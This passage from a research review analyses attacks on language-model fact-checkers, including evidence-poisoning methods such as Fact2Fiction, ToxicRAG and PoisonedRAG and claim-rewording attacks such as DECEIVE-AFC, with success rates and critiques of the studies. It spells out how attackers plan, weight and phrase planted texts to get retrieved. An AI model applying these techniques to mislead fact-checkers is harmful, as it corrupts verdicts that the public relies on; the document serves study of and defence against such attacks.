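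A verifier could keep the correct verdict when the genuine evidence was specific. For the false claim that the sea level at Tuvalu is not rising, the attacker planted a supposed leaked government report. The language model o1-mini mentioned the report but kept its "refuted" verdict, citing a tide gauge that showed a rise of 3.9 mm per year.

### Which models resisted best

Wu and colleagues tested eleven models. The next table gives the success rates when each model read ten passages, again averaged over the four benchmarks. "Open" means that anyone can download the model. Reasoning models work through a problem at length before they answer.

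| Model | Type | One planted passage | Five planted passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | Open | 59 | 87 |
| Mistral Small 24B | Open | 55 | 83 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Open | 57 | 83 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Open | 53 | 78 |
| Llama 3 8B | Open | 55 | 77 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Commercial | 47 | 78 |
| GPT-4o | Commercial | 38 | 68 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Commercial | 33 | 60 |
| QwQ | Reasoning | 56 | 78 |
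| DeepSeek-R1 | Reasoning | 46 | 71 |
| o1-mini | Reasoning | 48 | 63 |

A single false passage among ten was enough to reverse between a third and three-fifths of verdicts. The largest models were not consistently safer, since Llama 3.3 70B did about as badly as a model about a ninth its size.

Wu and colleagues' results do not support their claim that reasoning models were more vulnerable than the others. With five planted passages among ten, the reasoning models averaged about 70%, the same as the commercial ones, while the open models averaged 81%. Comparisons between similar models are mixed. QwQ was harder to fool than Qwen2.5-32B, a model of the same size from the same developer. Among OpenAI's models, o1-mini was slightly harder to fool than GPT-4o with five planted passages but easier with one. Longer reasoning evidently did not solve the problem, but there is little sign that it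 made the problem worse.

Refining passages against opposing evidence gave ADMIT an advantage over earlier attacks, especially with several passages. Against GPT-4o, five ADMIT passages among ten succeeded 68% of the time, compared with 57% for PoisonedRAG and 8% for direct instructions to return a certain verdict. ADMIT's advantage was smaller over CorruptRAG, an attack from *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) that plants one text per question, calling the true answer outdated and presenting the false one as current. With one planted passage, ADMIT succeeded against GPT-4o 38% of the time and CorruptRAG 35%, and both succeeded against o1-mini 48% of the time. When the attacker has only one passage, calling the true answer outdated apparently works nearly as well as refining the passage against opposing evidence.

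All eleven models date from early 2025 or before, and their developers have since released several newer generations. The success rates may therefore not hold for the best verifiers of late 2026.

### Justifications for the wrong verdict

Wu and colleagues report that the verifier's explanations never exposed a successful attack, either by pointing out the contradiction or by giving reasons that made no sense. In every such case, they found that the justification agreed with the false verdict and showed no sign of manipulation.

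The examples from Wu and colleagues suggest that a model can return the attacker's verdict without accepting the planted evidence. One true claim is that Florida is the only state bordering both the Gulf of Mexico and the Atlantic. The planted passage gave Alabama an Atlantic connection through a newly identified waterway. o1-mini answered "refuted", but its explanation was that only Florida borders both, which supports the claim. Llama 3.3 also answered "refuted", but its response included the incorrect statement that the evidence did not directly place Alabama on the Atlantic. Wu and colleagues also note that models' responses sometimes gave the attacker's verdict but included doubts about the evidence.

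An attentive reader could have caught the Florida error from the explanation alone. In the example about pets, the explanation would have made the error harder to catch, because it was coherent and named two respected health organisations.

### When the model already knows the answer

Wu and colleagues tested whether a model's own knowledge protects it by grouping FEVER claims according to whether the model's verdict from memory, its verdict with clean evidence, and the correct verdict agreed. When all three agreed, as they did for the claim that Franklin and Eleanor Roosevelt had six children, the attack succeeded 52% of the time. The success rate rose to 75% when the model's memory and the clean evidence led to different verdicts. It was 63% for the usual mix of claims.

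Knowing the answer seems to help, but the model still gave up a correct verdict about half the time. Even this modest benefit may come partly from the evidence, since claims in the first group also had clear supporting or refuting evidence in the collection, and the comparison cannot separate this effect from that of memory. The instructions may also have influenced the results, because they asked the model to verify the claim and described the retrieved passages as "relevant context" without warning that some might be false. A model could reasonably trust the passages over its memory.

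The attack succeeded 98% of the time on claims for which the model's verdict was "not enough information" both from memory and with clean evidence, such as the claim that the US Army officer Leslie Groves graduated tenth in his class. These claims were easier to attack because the attacker did not have to overturn a definite verdict. Still, the result agrees with Du and colleagues' finding that much older verifiers did worst when nothing in the collection contradicted the planted text. Language models store more facts than those verifiers did, which should leave fewer such claims, though not among claims about recent events.

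### Single passages and newer models

ToxicRAG, which Lu and colleagues published in September 2026, extends CorruptRAG's tactic of presenting the true answer as outdated. Its single planted document states the accepted answer, describes invented events that supposedly overturned it, and then claims that several named authorities now endorse the false answer. The attack succeeded on 86% to 91% of Natural Questions, 74% to 80% of HotpotQA questions and 61% to 63% of questions from MS-MARCO, a benchmark built from web pages. It matched or beat the best earlier single-document attack each time, by up to 11 percentage points.

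ToxicRAG covers only question answering, and its tests were easier for the attacker than the term "single-document" suggests. For Natural Questions, Lu and colleagues searched a sample of 115 to 127 clean passages instead of the full 2.7 million. They added the planted documents for all 100 questions together, so nearly half of the collection was false. The attacked models were also small, with 4 to 8 billion parameters. Still, the results suggest that once a document is retrieved, its content matters more than its exact rank. On Natural Questions, a planted document ranked first for 90% of questions with PoisonedRAG but only 47% with ToxicRAG, yet ToxicRAG succeeded about twice as often or more.

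There is less evidence about newer models, and most of it also comes from question answering. *GPE* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark that tests fact verification directly. The benchmark varies the share of planted evidence while keeping each claim and its correct verdict fixed. It also supplies each document's source and date, which ADMIT's verifiers lacked. The paper reports that planted evidence exposed weaknesses that tests on clean evidence had missed.

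*Needle-in-RAG* (2026) compared six language models under five poisoning attacks on question answering. Open models such as Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 often repeated the planted answer. GPT-5-mini, the most cautious of the six, mostly declined to answer, so the attackers seldom got the answer they wanted. Declining is usually safe in question answering, but in a fact-checker it amounts to a verdict of "not enough information", which can still help the attacker. ADMIT's success rate leaves out such cases. With five planted passages and five retrieved, ADMIT reversed GPT-4o's verdict for 81% of FEVER claims, while GPT-4o failed to keep its original verdict for 91%.

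## Poisoning fact-checkers that split a claim into questions

In ADMIT's main tests, each verifier read one set of passages about the whole claim. The agentic fact-checkers InFact and DEFAME instead run separate searches for the different things they need to know, so an attacker has to influence several searches to control the verdict. In August 2025, He and colleagues released Fact2Fiction, an attack designed to do this, which they describe as the first poisoning attack on agentic fact-checkers.

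### How InFact and DEFAME break up a claim

InFact generates all its questions before writing search queries for each one, whereas *DEFAME* (Braun, Rothermel and colleagues, 2024) has no fixed list of questions. Its language model plans some searches, summarises the results in a running report, reasons about the claim and picks a verdict. If the verdict is "not enough information", the model uses the report to plan further searches, for up to three rounds in all. On MOCHEG, another of the paper's benchmarks, accuracy fell from 59.2% to 47.7% when only one round was allowed.

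The same group built DEFAME and InFact. They made InFact by adapting DEFAME to the question-and-answer format of the AVeriTeC contest, so the two systems are closely related even though they divide claims differently.

He and colleagues show why splitting a claim into questions makes an attack harder, using the claim that Sean Connery wrote a letter refusing to appear in an Apple commercial. An attacker using PoisonedRAG, which joins a copy of the claim to false supporting text, might plant passages in which Connery's friends confirm that he wrote to Steve Jobs. A verifier that searches for the claim itself will probably retrieve these passages and accept them as true. An agentic fact-checker may also ask what kind of source first published the story. The planted passages do not answer that question, so the search is more likely to return a true text that traces the letter to Scoopertino,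 a satirical website that invents news about Apple. This one answer can outweigh several false ones because it shows that the letter began as a joke.

To measure the effect of dividing a claim into questions, He and colleagues also attacked a verifier they call Simple, which searches once for the whole claim and reads the five nearest texts. When the planted texts amounted to 1% of a claim's clean texts, PoisonedRAG reversed 42.4% of Simple's verdicts, 33.5% of DEFAME's and 35.8% of InFact's. At 8%, it reversed 57.4%, 42.4% and 45.3%. Dividing the claim therefore helped against PoisonedRAG, but the attack still reversed at least a third of the verdicts. Dividing the claim did not help InFact against machine-written false texts without the copied claim, an attack that He and colleagues trace to Du and colleagues. At 1%, this attack reversed 25.7% of Simple's verdicts and 31.8% of InFact's.

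The Connery example suggests that general passages fail because the verifier's searches do not find them. He and colleagues measured this with the successful injection rate, the share of retrieved texts that the attacker planted. For PoisonedRAG at 1%, it was 69.1% on Simple, 65.6% on DEFAME and only 24.7% on InFact. The explanation fits InFact but not DEFAME, which retrieved nearly as large a share of planted text as Simple did. DEFAME must have resisted mainly because the planted texts it retrieved were less persuasive.

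InFact's low rate may be partly due to the number of texts it retrieves. If a verifier generates ten questions and retrieves five texts for each, eight planted texts can make up only 16% of the fifty results, unless several searches return the same planted text.

### How Fact2Fiction plans its evidence

The attacker first submits the target claim to the fact-checker and saves the verdict and justification. One language-model agent, the Planner, then decides what the false evidence should establish, and a second, the Executor, writes it.

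Another example in the paper is the claim that New Zealand's new Food Bill bans gardening. The fact-checker refutes it, explaining that the bill puts minor limits on community gardening but affirms people's right to grow food for themselves and trade it. The Planner first acts as a fact-checker and splits the claim into up to ten questions, such as whether the bill says that gardening is banned and how the public reacted to it. These questions are guesses at what the victim will ask, and they do not have to match exactly because the retriever searches for related meanings rather than identical words.

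The Planner then chooses a false answer to each question. It plans the answers together because answers planned separately might contradict one another, and a fact-checker that compares them might notice. It also uses the justification to decide what the answers should deny. Without the justification, it might answer only that the bill restricts gardening. The justification shows that the verdict depends on the right to grow and trade food, so the Planner invents strict registration rules that severely limit both. Even this answer describes a heavy restriction rather than a ban, so a strict verifier could accept it and still refute the claim.

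Some questions affect the verdict more than others. What the bill says about gardening matters more than the public's reaction to it, so the Planner uses the justification to give each question a weight from 0 to 10. The number of texts for question $k$ is

$$m_k = \left\lceil m \cdot \frac{w_k}{\sum_{s=1}^{l} w_s} \right\rceil$$

Here $m$ is the total number of texts the attacker can plant, $w_k$ is the question's weight, $l$ is the number of questions, and the brackets mean rounding up. Suppose the attacker has eight texts and three questions with weights 5, 2 and 1. The weights add up to 8, so the first question gets 8 × 5/8 = 5 texts, the second gets two and the third gets one.

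Rounding up can exceed the budget. With a budget of eight texts and ten equally important questions, each question would be due 0.8 of a text and would get a whole one, making ten texts in total. With a budget of one text, the formula would give one to every question that has any weight. He and colleagues say that their smallest setting, 0.1%, allowed at most one planted text per claim, so they must have limited the total some other way at that setting. If they did not also limit it at 1%, Fact2Fiction may have had several more texts per claim than the attacks they compared it with.

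To get the evidence retrieved, the Planner writes up to five search queries that a fact-checker might use for each question. The Executor writes texts of at most 30 words that present the planned answer as ordinary information, and puts a randomly chosen query in front of each text. PoisonedRAG puts the claim there instead, which works best when the victim searches for the claim itself.

### Results on AVeriTeC

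The tests on AVeriTeC's development set covered the claims that each verifier had correctly judged to be supported or refuted before the attack: 269 for DEFAME, 274 for InFact and 265 for Simple. Poisoning rates of 1%, 2%, 4% and 8% meant planting about 8, 16, 33 and 66 texts per claim. In the main tests, the attacker and the verifiers all used GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024. The table shows the attack success rate, which is the percentage of verdicts that the attack reversed.

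| Verifier | Attack | 1% | 2% | 4% | 8% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | PoisonedRAG | 42.4 | 49.4 | 54.7 | 57.4 |
| Simple | Fact2Fiction | 43.4 | 53.2 | 66.0 | 65.7 |
| DEFAME | PoisonedRAG | 33.5 | 40.9 | 45.0 | 42.4 |
| DEFAME | Fact2Fiction | 42.4 | 52.0 | 58.4 | 63.6 |
| InFact | PoisonedRAG | 35.8 | 43.1 | 42.3 | 45.3 |
| InFact | Fact2Fiction | 46.0 | 54.5 | 56.6 | 59.9 |

Fact2Fiction's success rate was 8.9 to 21.2 percentage points higher than PoisonedRAG's on the two agentic systems, DEFAME and InFact. At a poisoning rate of 1%, Fact2Fiction succeeded about as often on DEFAME (42.4%) and InFact (46.0%) as on Simple (43.4%), so splitting the claim into questions gave almost no protection once the attacker split it too. On Simple, Fact2Fiction led PoisonedRAG by only one percentage point at that rate, which suggests that its advantage at low poisoning rates comes from matching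 the fact-checker's questions.

Fact2Fiction's planted texts were more persuasive than PoisonedRAG's as well as easier to find. At a 1% poisoning rate on InFact, about a quarter of the retrieved evidence was false under either attack (25.4% for Fact2Fiction and 24.7% for PoisonedRAG), but Fact2Fiction reversed nearly half of the verdicts, ten percentage points more than PoisonedRAG.

Many other verdicts became wrong without reversing. The system fail rate, which also counts changes to "not enough information" or "conflicting evidence", was 55.8% on DEFAME and 65.3% on InFact at 1%. InFact therefore gave a wrong verdict other than the one the attacker wanted for about 19% of its claims.

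These rates are probably somewhat too high, because a language model can give different verdicts on different runs. He and colleagues kept only the claims that a verifier got right on a clean run, so any later change due to chance looks like an effect of the attack. They don't report a second clean run, which would show how common such changes are. Their simplest attack plants either the false claim itself or, for a true claim, a statement that it is false. This attack reversed 14.6% of InFact's verdicts at 1%, so chance probably accounts for fewer reversals than that. Chance should affect all the attacks about equally, so it should have little effect on the differences between them.

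The published rates also combine two kinds of error, endorsing false claims and rejecting true ones. AVeriTeC's development set has 305 refuted claims and 122 supported ones, so most of the attacked claims were probably false. Earlier attackers found true claims much harder to discredit, and the combined rates do not show whether Fact2Fiction overcame this.

### When more planted text stops helping

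He et al. report that Fact2Fiction needed only 6.3% to 12.5% as many texts as PoisonedRAG for a similar effect. These figures compare Fact2Fiction at 1% on InFact and 2% on DEFAME with PoisonedRAG at 16%. They overstate Fact2Fiction's advantage, because PoisonedRAG gained little from most of those texts. On InFact, PoisonedRAG reversed 43.1% of verdicts at 2% and 45.3% at 8%, so Fact2Fiction's 46.0% at 1% is only slightly better than PoisonedRAG's result with twice as many texts. On DEFAME, Fact2Fiction at 1% (42.4%) also roughly matched PoisonedRAG at 2% (40.9%). A more realistic estimate is that Fact2Fiction needs half as many texts as PoisonedRAG when few are used.

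The paper uses "saturation point" to mean the point where extra texts stop helping the attack. On DEFAME, direct instructions to return a certain verdict levelled off at about 22% once the poisoning rate reached 2%. On Simple, the same instructions rose from 35.1% to 40.0% as the poisoning rate increased from 4% to 8%, so the saturation point depends on the verifier as well as the attack.

PoisonedRAG probably saturates because its texts all argue for the whole claim, so each additional text adds little. At a budget of 8%, its texts made up 83.9% of what DEFAME retrieved, but it reversed slightly fewer verdicts than at 4%. Fact2Fiction can use a larger budget to answer more of the victim's questions. Its success on DEFAME was still rising at 8%, but on InFact it rose slowly after 2%, and on Simple it had stopped rising by 4%.

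With Fact2Fiction at a poisoning rate of 8%, 95.1% of the texts that DEFAME retrieved were false, but DEFAME kept the correct verdict for about a quarter of the claims. It may have relied on the few clean texts or on what GPT-4o mini had learned in training, or some of the planted texts may have been unconvincing. He and colleagues suggest that researchers look for designs that make the success rate of attacks level off at a low value. To do that, researchers would need to know which of these explanations is right.

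### Which parts of the plan mattered

He and colleagues removed parts of the attack one at a time. In one version, the Planner wrote false answers without using the justification. In another, the Planner gave every question the same number of texts. In a third, the Executor began each text with the claim instead of a likely search query, as PoisonedRAG does. The table shows the success rates in percent.

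| Version of Fact2Fiction | DEFAME, 1% | DEFAME, 8% | InFact, 1% | InFact, 8% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 42.4 | 63.6 | 46.0 | 59.9 |
| Answers written without the justification | 40.9 | 59.9 | 43.4 | 53.3 |
| Same number of texts for every question | 34.6 | 59.6 | 33.6 | 56.9 |
| Claim instead of search query | 39.4 | 49.4 | 43.4 | 47.8 |

When the attacker had only about eight texts, choosing which questions to attack mattered most. When the attacker spread the texts evenly, Fact2Fiction did about as well as PoisonedRAG, which reversed 33.5% of DEFAME's verdicts and 35.8% of InFact's. The effect shrank as the budget grew, because an attacker with 66 texts can cover every question. On InFact, the gap fell from 12.4 points at a 1% budget to 1.9 points at 2%.

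The search queries mattered more at larger budgets. Without them, Fact2Fiction lost 14.2 points on DEFAME and 12.1 on InFact at an 8% budget, which removed most of its lead over PoisonedRAG. An attacker who has written plenty of evidence still needs the verifier's searches to find it, and copies of the claim match only some of those searches.

### Other retrievers and language models

Changing the retriever made little difference. When He and colleagues replaced the default retriever with Qwen-3, an embedding model about four times larger, the success rates at 1% were 40.9% on DEFAME and 46.0% on InFact. With a third retriever, Stella, planted texts made up nearly the same share of the results as before. This is expected, because any good retriever ranks a text highly when it begins with a likely search query and then answers it.

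The attacker does not need to use the same language model as the victim. When Gemini 2.0 Flash planned and wrote the evidence against DEFAME, which still ran on GPT-4o mini, the success rate was 41.6% at 1% and 61.0% at 8%. With DeepSeek-V3, a stronger model than GPT-4o mini, the rates were 50.9% and 70.6%. He and colleagues say that PoisonedRAG did not improve with stronger models, but their figures leave this uncertain. Its success rate at 1% was 33.8% with DeepSeek-V3, while they give the rate with GPT-4o mini as 25.2% in one table and 33.5% in three others.

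The victim's language model mattered much more. The next table shows success rates on DEFAME for different victim models, with the attacker always using GPT-4o mini.

| Model inside DEFAME | PoisonedRAG, 1% | Fact2Fiction, 1% | PoisonedRAG, 8% | Fact2Fiction, 8% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 33.5 | 42.4 | 42.4 | 63.6 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 21.4 | 24.4 | 29.4 | 46.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 21.8 | 25.5 | 28.9 | 46.6 |

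He and colleagues conclude from these tests that the attack's effectiveness does not depend on the language model. Fact2Fiction beat PoisonedRAG every time, but switching DEFAME to another model cut Fact2Fiction's success at 1% from 42% to about 25%. PoisonedRAG's success fell by less than that when the target was DEFAME instead of Simple. Fact2Fiction's lead at 1% also shrank to three or four points. The main results therefore come from attacks on a fairly weak victim, though an attacker who can reverse a quarter of verdicts with eight short texts is still a serious problem.

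Nobody appears to have published a test of Fact2Fiction on the models of late 2026. The GPE benchmark of Wang and colleagues gives some indication of whether dividing a claim protects newer models. It includes SAFE, which splits a text into single facts and checks each one. The researchers gave every verifier the same three documents and replaced one of them with a false document in the style of PoisonedRAG. With GPT-5.4, SAFE's accuracy fell from 49.2% to 21.2%, while the model's accuracy when asked for a single judgment fell only from 50.2% to 37.9%. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, accuracy fell from 46.2% to 28.4% for SAFE and from 52.7% to 39.3% for the single judgment.

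Accuracy was low even on clean evidence because GPE has six possible verdicts, including "mostly true" and "half true". When Wang and colleagues gave partial credit for near misses, SAFE still lost about twice as much as the single judgment on GPT-5.4, but about the same on DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The test also removes the main benefit of dividing a claim in the Connery example, because new questions cannot bring in evidence from outside the three documents. The test still shows that asking more questions about the same poisoned evidence gives no reliable protection.

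Searching in steps may add a weakness. Wu and colleagues observed that agents designed to reach a goal tend to settle on a confident answer when sources conflict, instead of withholding judgment. DEFAME could encourage this because it searches again after a verdict of "not enough information" but stops after any other verdict. An attacker therefore has to mislead it in only one round, and gets another chance if the first round ends in "not enough information".

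### The case for publishing justifications

He and colleagues conclude that fact-checkers face a trade-off between transparency and security, because justifications raised the attack's success by up to 12.4 points. That figure is the gap on InFact at 1% between dividing the texts by importance and dividing them evenly. But an attacker without a justification would not have to divide them evenly, because a language model could probably guess from the claim alone that the wording of the Food Bill matters more than the public's reaction to it. The 12.4 points therefore measure the gain from setting priorities, and the justification may account for only part of that gain.

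Using the justification to write the answers added less, between 1.5 and 6.6 points across the two systems and four budgets. These figures may understate the justification's value, because the attacker in that comparison still used it to divide the budget. He and colleagues did not test an attack that ranked the questions but used the justification neither to write the answers nor to divide the budget. That test would come closest to measuring what an attacker loses when a fact-checker publishes only its verdicts.

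Hiding justifications would make verdicts harder to understand, check and challenge. Braun and colleagues added a stage to DEFAME that condenses its long report into a short explanation with links, so that ordinary readers can understand the verdict and human fact-checkers can verify it. They also worry that governments or platforms could use such a system to suppress dissent, and argue that users must be able to challenge its decisions. If a platform labels someone's post false, that person cannot easily appeal without knowing which evidence the system relied on.

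People seem to find the explanations useful. Braun and colleagues collected 185 ratings of fact-checking reports on 36 claims, some written by DEFAME and others by GPT-4o reasoning step by step without searching. The raters found the two equally coherent, but judged that DEFAME's reports justified their verdicts better. These ratings don't show whether readers would notice planted evidence, which was often hard to spot in the justifications from the ADMIT tests. But readers who have the links can at least check where the evidence came from.

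An attacker may also be able to get a justification without querying the target fact-checker. Braun and colleagues have released DEFAME's code, so anyone can run a copy, submit a claim and read the explanation. It is unclear how well this would work against a different fact-checker, because He and colleagues always took the justification from the system they then attacked. If borrowed justifications worked nearly as well, hiding the real ones would protect very little. On the present evidence, I think the case for hiding them is weak, because every honest user would lose a safeguard in order to withhold information that attackers can partly guess or reproduce.

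### What the attacker has to be able to do

Fact2Fiction is a black-box attack, but He and colleagues acknowledge that it writes questions much as InFact does, so an attacker targeting InFact starts with a good idea of how that system works. The results on DEFAME are better evidence that the attacker's guesses carry over to a different design.

The attack assumes that the attacker can query the fact-checker first, which is realistic for public services such as the bots on X. But the attacker has to submit a claim, read the answer, write the false evidence and get it into the collection before the people they want to mislead ask about the same claim. This is easy for an attacker who invented the claim and can choose when to spread it. It is harder with a rumour that is already circulating, because many people will have read the correct verdict by the time the false evidence is in place.

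Letting the attacker write into each claim's own evidence set is a much stronger assumption. AVeriTeC's organisers built these sets by searching Google for material related to each claim, so a real page would have to appear in those searches to be included. In the experiment, the planted texts start inside the set and are ranked only by how close their meaning is to the search query, which favours a text that opens with that query.

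The planted texts' short length may also help them get retrieved. *AIC CTU system at AVeriTeC* (2024), which describes another entry in the contest, reports that the median document in these sets is 28 sentences long. A planted text is a query and up to 30 words, so if 1% of the texts are planted, they contain far less than 1% of the words. A retriever that represents each text with a single embedding will probably place a short text on exactly the right point closer to the query than a long article that mentions the point once.

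Qazi and colleagues cite evidence that write access can be cheap. Carlini and colleagues found in 2024 that an attacker could get malicious content into widely used collections, including copies of Wikipedia, for less than $60 by exploiting expired web domains and timing edits to Wikipedia. Those collections are downloadable copies of the web, so the result applies most directly to a verifier that searches a stored copy. It does not show that a new page would rank highly in a live search.

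On the live web, DEFAME takes the top three Google results for each query rather than the five nearest texts from a fixed set, so a planted page has to outrank nearly everything else on the subject. DEFAME also ignores pages published after the claim when the claim's date is available. Braun and colleagues added this rule to keep later fact-checks from giving away the answer in tests, but it would also block evidence that an attacker wrote in response to a published verdict, unless the attacker could backdate the page. A service that checks breaking news could hardly keep this rule, because the best evidence often appears after the claim.

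DEFAME has little defence against a false page that reaches the top three. It uses no outside ratings of how trustworthy a source is, and relies on Google's checks and on drawing evidence from several sources. Braun and colleagues list this as a limitation and say that their results do not yet justify using the system in the real world.

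## Rewording claims to mislead a fact-checker's web search

An attacker who cannot get a false page into DEFAME's top three search results can still influence which pages appear there by rewording the claim, because DEFAME plans its searches from the claim. *DECEIVE-AFC* (Ou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied attackers who control only the claim's wording. The reworded claims were meant to state the same facts as the originals, but cut DEFAME's accuracy from 78.7% to 53.7%.

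### How wording selects the evidence

Ou and colleagues describe a fact-checker as a function:

$$f(c, E(c)) = (y, j)$$

Here $c$ is the claim, $E(c)$ is the evidence the fact-checker retrieves for it, $y$ is the verdict and $j$ is the justification. If the attacker replaces $c$ with a reworded claim $c'$, the fact-checker computes $f(c', E(c'))$, so the evidence can change along with the claim. In tests like FactEval, where researchers supply the right passages, only the claim changes.

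To check the false claim "Mount Kilimanjaro is in Kenya", a verifier might search for "Mount Kilimanjaro location", and nearly every result would place it in Tanzania. An attacker could reword the claim as "Africa's tallest peak, a dormant volcano long popular with trekkers, stands in the country whose capital is Nairobi". The verifier might then search for "dormant volcano trekking Nairobi", which would probably return pages about Mount Kenya. Mount Kenya is also an old volcano popular with trekkers, and it is in Kenya, so a careless verifier could take these pages as support. A careful verifier would first work out which peak is Africa's tallest and then search for it by name, but that extra step can go wrong.

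Verifiers commonly take their search terms from the claim. The verifier in *Towards Robust Fact-Checking* (2025) searches with the claim's keywords and names, along with synonyms and alternative phrasings. Synonyms can make up for an unusual word in the claim, but they can't easily supply a name that the claim leaves out.

A claim can misdirect a search even when nobody intends it to. Walters, Chen and Toni (2026), in *Retrieved but Not Read*, asked GPT-5.6 Luna, a small OpenAI model with web search, whether "Alex Chriss is the CEO of PayPal" was accurate in August 2026. Luna searched PayPal's website for Chriss's name and job title, opened none of the 18 results, and confirmed the claim, although Enrique Lores had become CEO in March. A search for PayPal's current CEO, without a name, would have been more likely to find Lores. Luna usually did better, correctly answering 93.5% of open questions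 about recently changed facts.

### How DECEIVE-AFC finds a rewording

Ou and colleagues group their strategies into three families:

| Family | Changes to the claim | What they disturb |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine misguidance | Rare synonyms, descriptions in place of names, extra background, keywords spread over several clauses | The search query, and through it the choice of sources |
| LLM reasoning disruption | True but irrelevant statements, nested clauses, speculative phrasing, double negatives | Matching the evidence to the claim and choosing a verdict |
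| Structural complexity escalation | Chains of relations in place of a direct statement | Both searching and reasoning, since one failed step breaks the chain |

The Kilimanjaro example combines the first and third families. Breakers in the FEVER 2.0 contest had also used chains of relations, but against verifiers that searched a fixed copy of Wikipedia.

The attacker knows nothing about the target's internals and tests each rewording on a surrogate, so it does not need to query the target while rewording. The surrogate is GPT-4o-search-preview, a version of GPT-4o that searches the web. In each round, one GPT-4o agent rewords the claim, and the surrogate returns a verdict and justification. A second GPT-4o agent analyses how these differ from the surrogate's response to the original claim, while a separate module checks that the rewording keeps the claim's meaning. A planner then decides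 whether to stop, refine the same version, try another variant from the same family or switch families. The process runs for up to ten rounds. Ou and colleagues also require the justification to be relevant to the claim, because an irrelevant one could alert a person reading it.

### Results on three fact-checkers

The researchers used 1,642 claims from the MOCHEG benchmark, split almost evenly between true and false. When they had no valid rewording of a claim, they kept the original. Besides DEFAME, they attacked HiSS, which splits a claim into smaller claims and checks each through a series of questions, and LEMMA, which writes several search queries and gives the results to a language model. The paper does not name the language models the three systems use. For comparison, the researchers tried four spelling changes from FactEval. The table shows accuracy in percent.

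| Wording of the claims | Surrogate | HiSS | LEMMA | DEFAME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 90.5 | 77.5 | 66.1 | 78.7 |
| LEET | | | 55.2 | 70.6 |
| Homoglyphs | | 69.1 | 59.7 | 71.9 |
| Adjacent letters swapped | | 70.1 | 59.1 | 73.1 |
| Phonetic spellings | | 73.4 | 57.5 | 71.9 |
| DECEIVE-AFC | 57.4 | 61.9 | 51.1 | 53.7 |

Rewordings developed on the surrogate transferred to all three targets, but lowered their accuracy by 15 to 25 points, compared with 33 for the surrogate. Under attack, LEMMA and DEFAME did little better than guessing, which would get about 50%. DECEIVE-AFC was clearly stronger than LEET's spelling changes on DEFAME, but only four points stronger on LEMMA. HiSS has no LEET result because it often refused to judge such garbled claims.

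Accuracy is a safer basis for comparison than the published attack success rates, which for DECEIVE-AFC are 36.6% on the surrogate, 31.4% on DEFAME, 19.5% on HiSS and 18.8% on LEMMA. DECEIVE-AFC's rate on the surrogate matches the share of originally correct verdicts that it overturned, but the rates for the spelling changes are close to the fall in accuracy. For example, homoglyphs have a success rate of 8.5% on HiSS and lowered its accuracy by 8.4 points. If the two sets of rates have different denominators, they exaggerate DECEIVE-AFC's lead.

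The attack also doesn't reliably produce one particular verdict. The paper's precision and recall figures imply that the surrogate under attack correctly classified about 40% of the claims in one class and 75% in the other. For LEMMA the imbalance was reversed, at about 80% and 23%. Much of the measured damage may therefore not help someone who wants false claims to pass as true.

Ou and colleagues note that the surrogate often finds published articles that contain the original claim and its verdict. Rewording the claim could make these fact-checks harder to find, which probably explains some of the surrogate's loss. To avoid such leaks, *Towards Automated Fact-Checking of Real-World Claims* (2025) excluded well-known American fact-checking sites and any search snippet with words such as "debunk", which left 667 claims with no evidence. Repeating the attack with a similar filter would show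 how much of its effect comes from hiding existing fact-checks. That effect would still harm a working fact-checker, but it would not apply to new claims that nobody has checked.

Ou and colleagues found that more rounds of refinement raised the success rate, though each extra round helped less. They did not test the three families separately, so it is unclear whether disturbing the search or the reasoning mattered more. They argue that successful attacks change how the fact-checker uses evidence, because its justifications shared fewer words with the original ones after successful attacks (a ROUGE-1 word-overlap score of 0.47) than after failed ones (0.62). This is weak evidence, since a justification for the opposite verdict would use different words anyway.

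### Damage to the search and damage to the verdict

*LLM-Based Adversarial Persuasion Attacks on Fact-Checking Systems* (Leite, Razuvayevskaya and colleagues, 2026) separately measures how rewording claims affects retrieval and verification. The researchers had a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B, rewrite claims using persuasion techniques common in propaganda. The claims came from FEVER and from FEVEROUS, a related benchmark with longer claims and evidence that includes tables. The researchers tested retrievers on the rewritten claims, then gave verifiers the right evidence to see whether they still made mistakes.

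The most damaging technique was obfuscation, which replaces specific terms with vague ones, such as "50 days" with "approximately one and a half months". It reduced the share of needed evidence that appeared in the top five results by 54 percentage points for a keyword retriever and 44 for an embedding-based one. This is direct evidence that wording can control what a verifier finds, although the retrievers searched Wikipedia rather than the live web. Even with the right evidence, a verifier accepted obfuscated versions of 38% of the false FEVER claims it had rejected in their original wording, and 15% of those from FEVEROUS.

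Repeating part of the claim lowered the keyword retriever's score by only six points, but it still led the fact-checker to accept 17% of false claims. A better retriever would therefore not stop every attack of this kind.

Bethany, Vishwamitra and colleagues (*CAMOUFLAGE*, 2025) had already used language models to attack fact-checkers that search the web. One GPT-4o agent reworded claims, and another improved the first agent's instructions after each failure. Unlike Ou and colleagues' attacker, theirs tested rewordings on the target itself, with at most ten queries per claim, and received only a true-or-false verdict. They took 500 political statements from PolitiFact and counted only those the target had judged correctly before rewording.

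| Target | Success rate (%) | Without improved instructions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity's Sonar | 20.0 | 14.6 |
| ICL | 30.4 | 20.1 |
| Verifact | 40.3 | 35.9 |
| ClaimBuster | 97.0 | 95.0 |

ICL and Verifact are research systems, and ClaimBuster is one of the oldest automated fact-checkers. ClaimBuster often answered "not enough information", which counted as an error, so its 97% is a poor measure of how often it rated false statements as true. The average for the other three is 30%, which roughly matches DECEIVE-AFC's results. About 85% of the statements in the full dataset are false, so most successful attacks on these three probably made a false statement pass as true.

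Older attacks that swap letters or synonyms succeeded at most 4% of the time against the same three systems. Bethany and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was unfair to the older attacks, which had to rely on a surrogate for guidance. Both teams used GPT-4o to write their attacks, so neither set of results reliably shows how attackers and fact-checkers compare in late 2026.

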